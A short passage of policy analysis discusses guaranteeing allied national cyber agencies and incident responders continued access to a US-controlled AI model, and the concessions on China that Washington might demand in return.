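A narrower guarantee looks more realistic. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest protecting access for national cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries, even when everyone else loses it. If the supplier is worried about misuse, it has little reason to break this promise, because cutting off defenders makes attacks more damaging. Lutnick followed the same reasoning in his June 26 exemption, but he gave it to American organisations. To extend it to a British or French agency, Washington would have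 to trust that agency's security and the foreign staff who would use the model.

In return, Washington may ask for limits on cooperation with China, like those the United Arab Emirates accepted as part of its AI partnership with the United States. A European government that agreed might have to give up its reserve of Chinese models, which would leave it without a backup if Washington broke the agreement.
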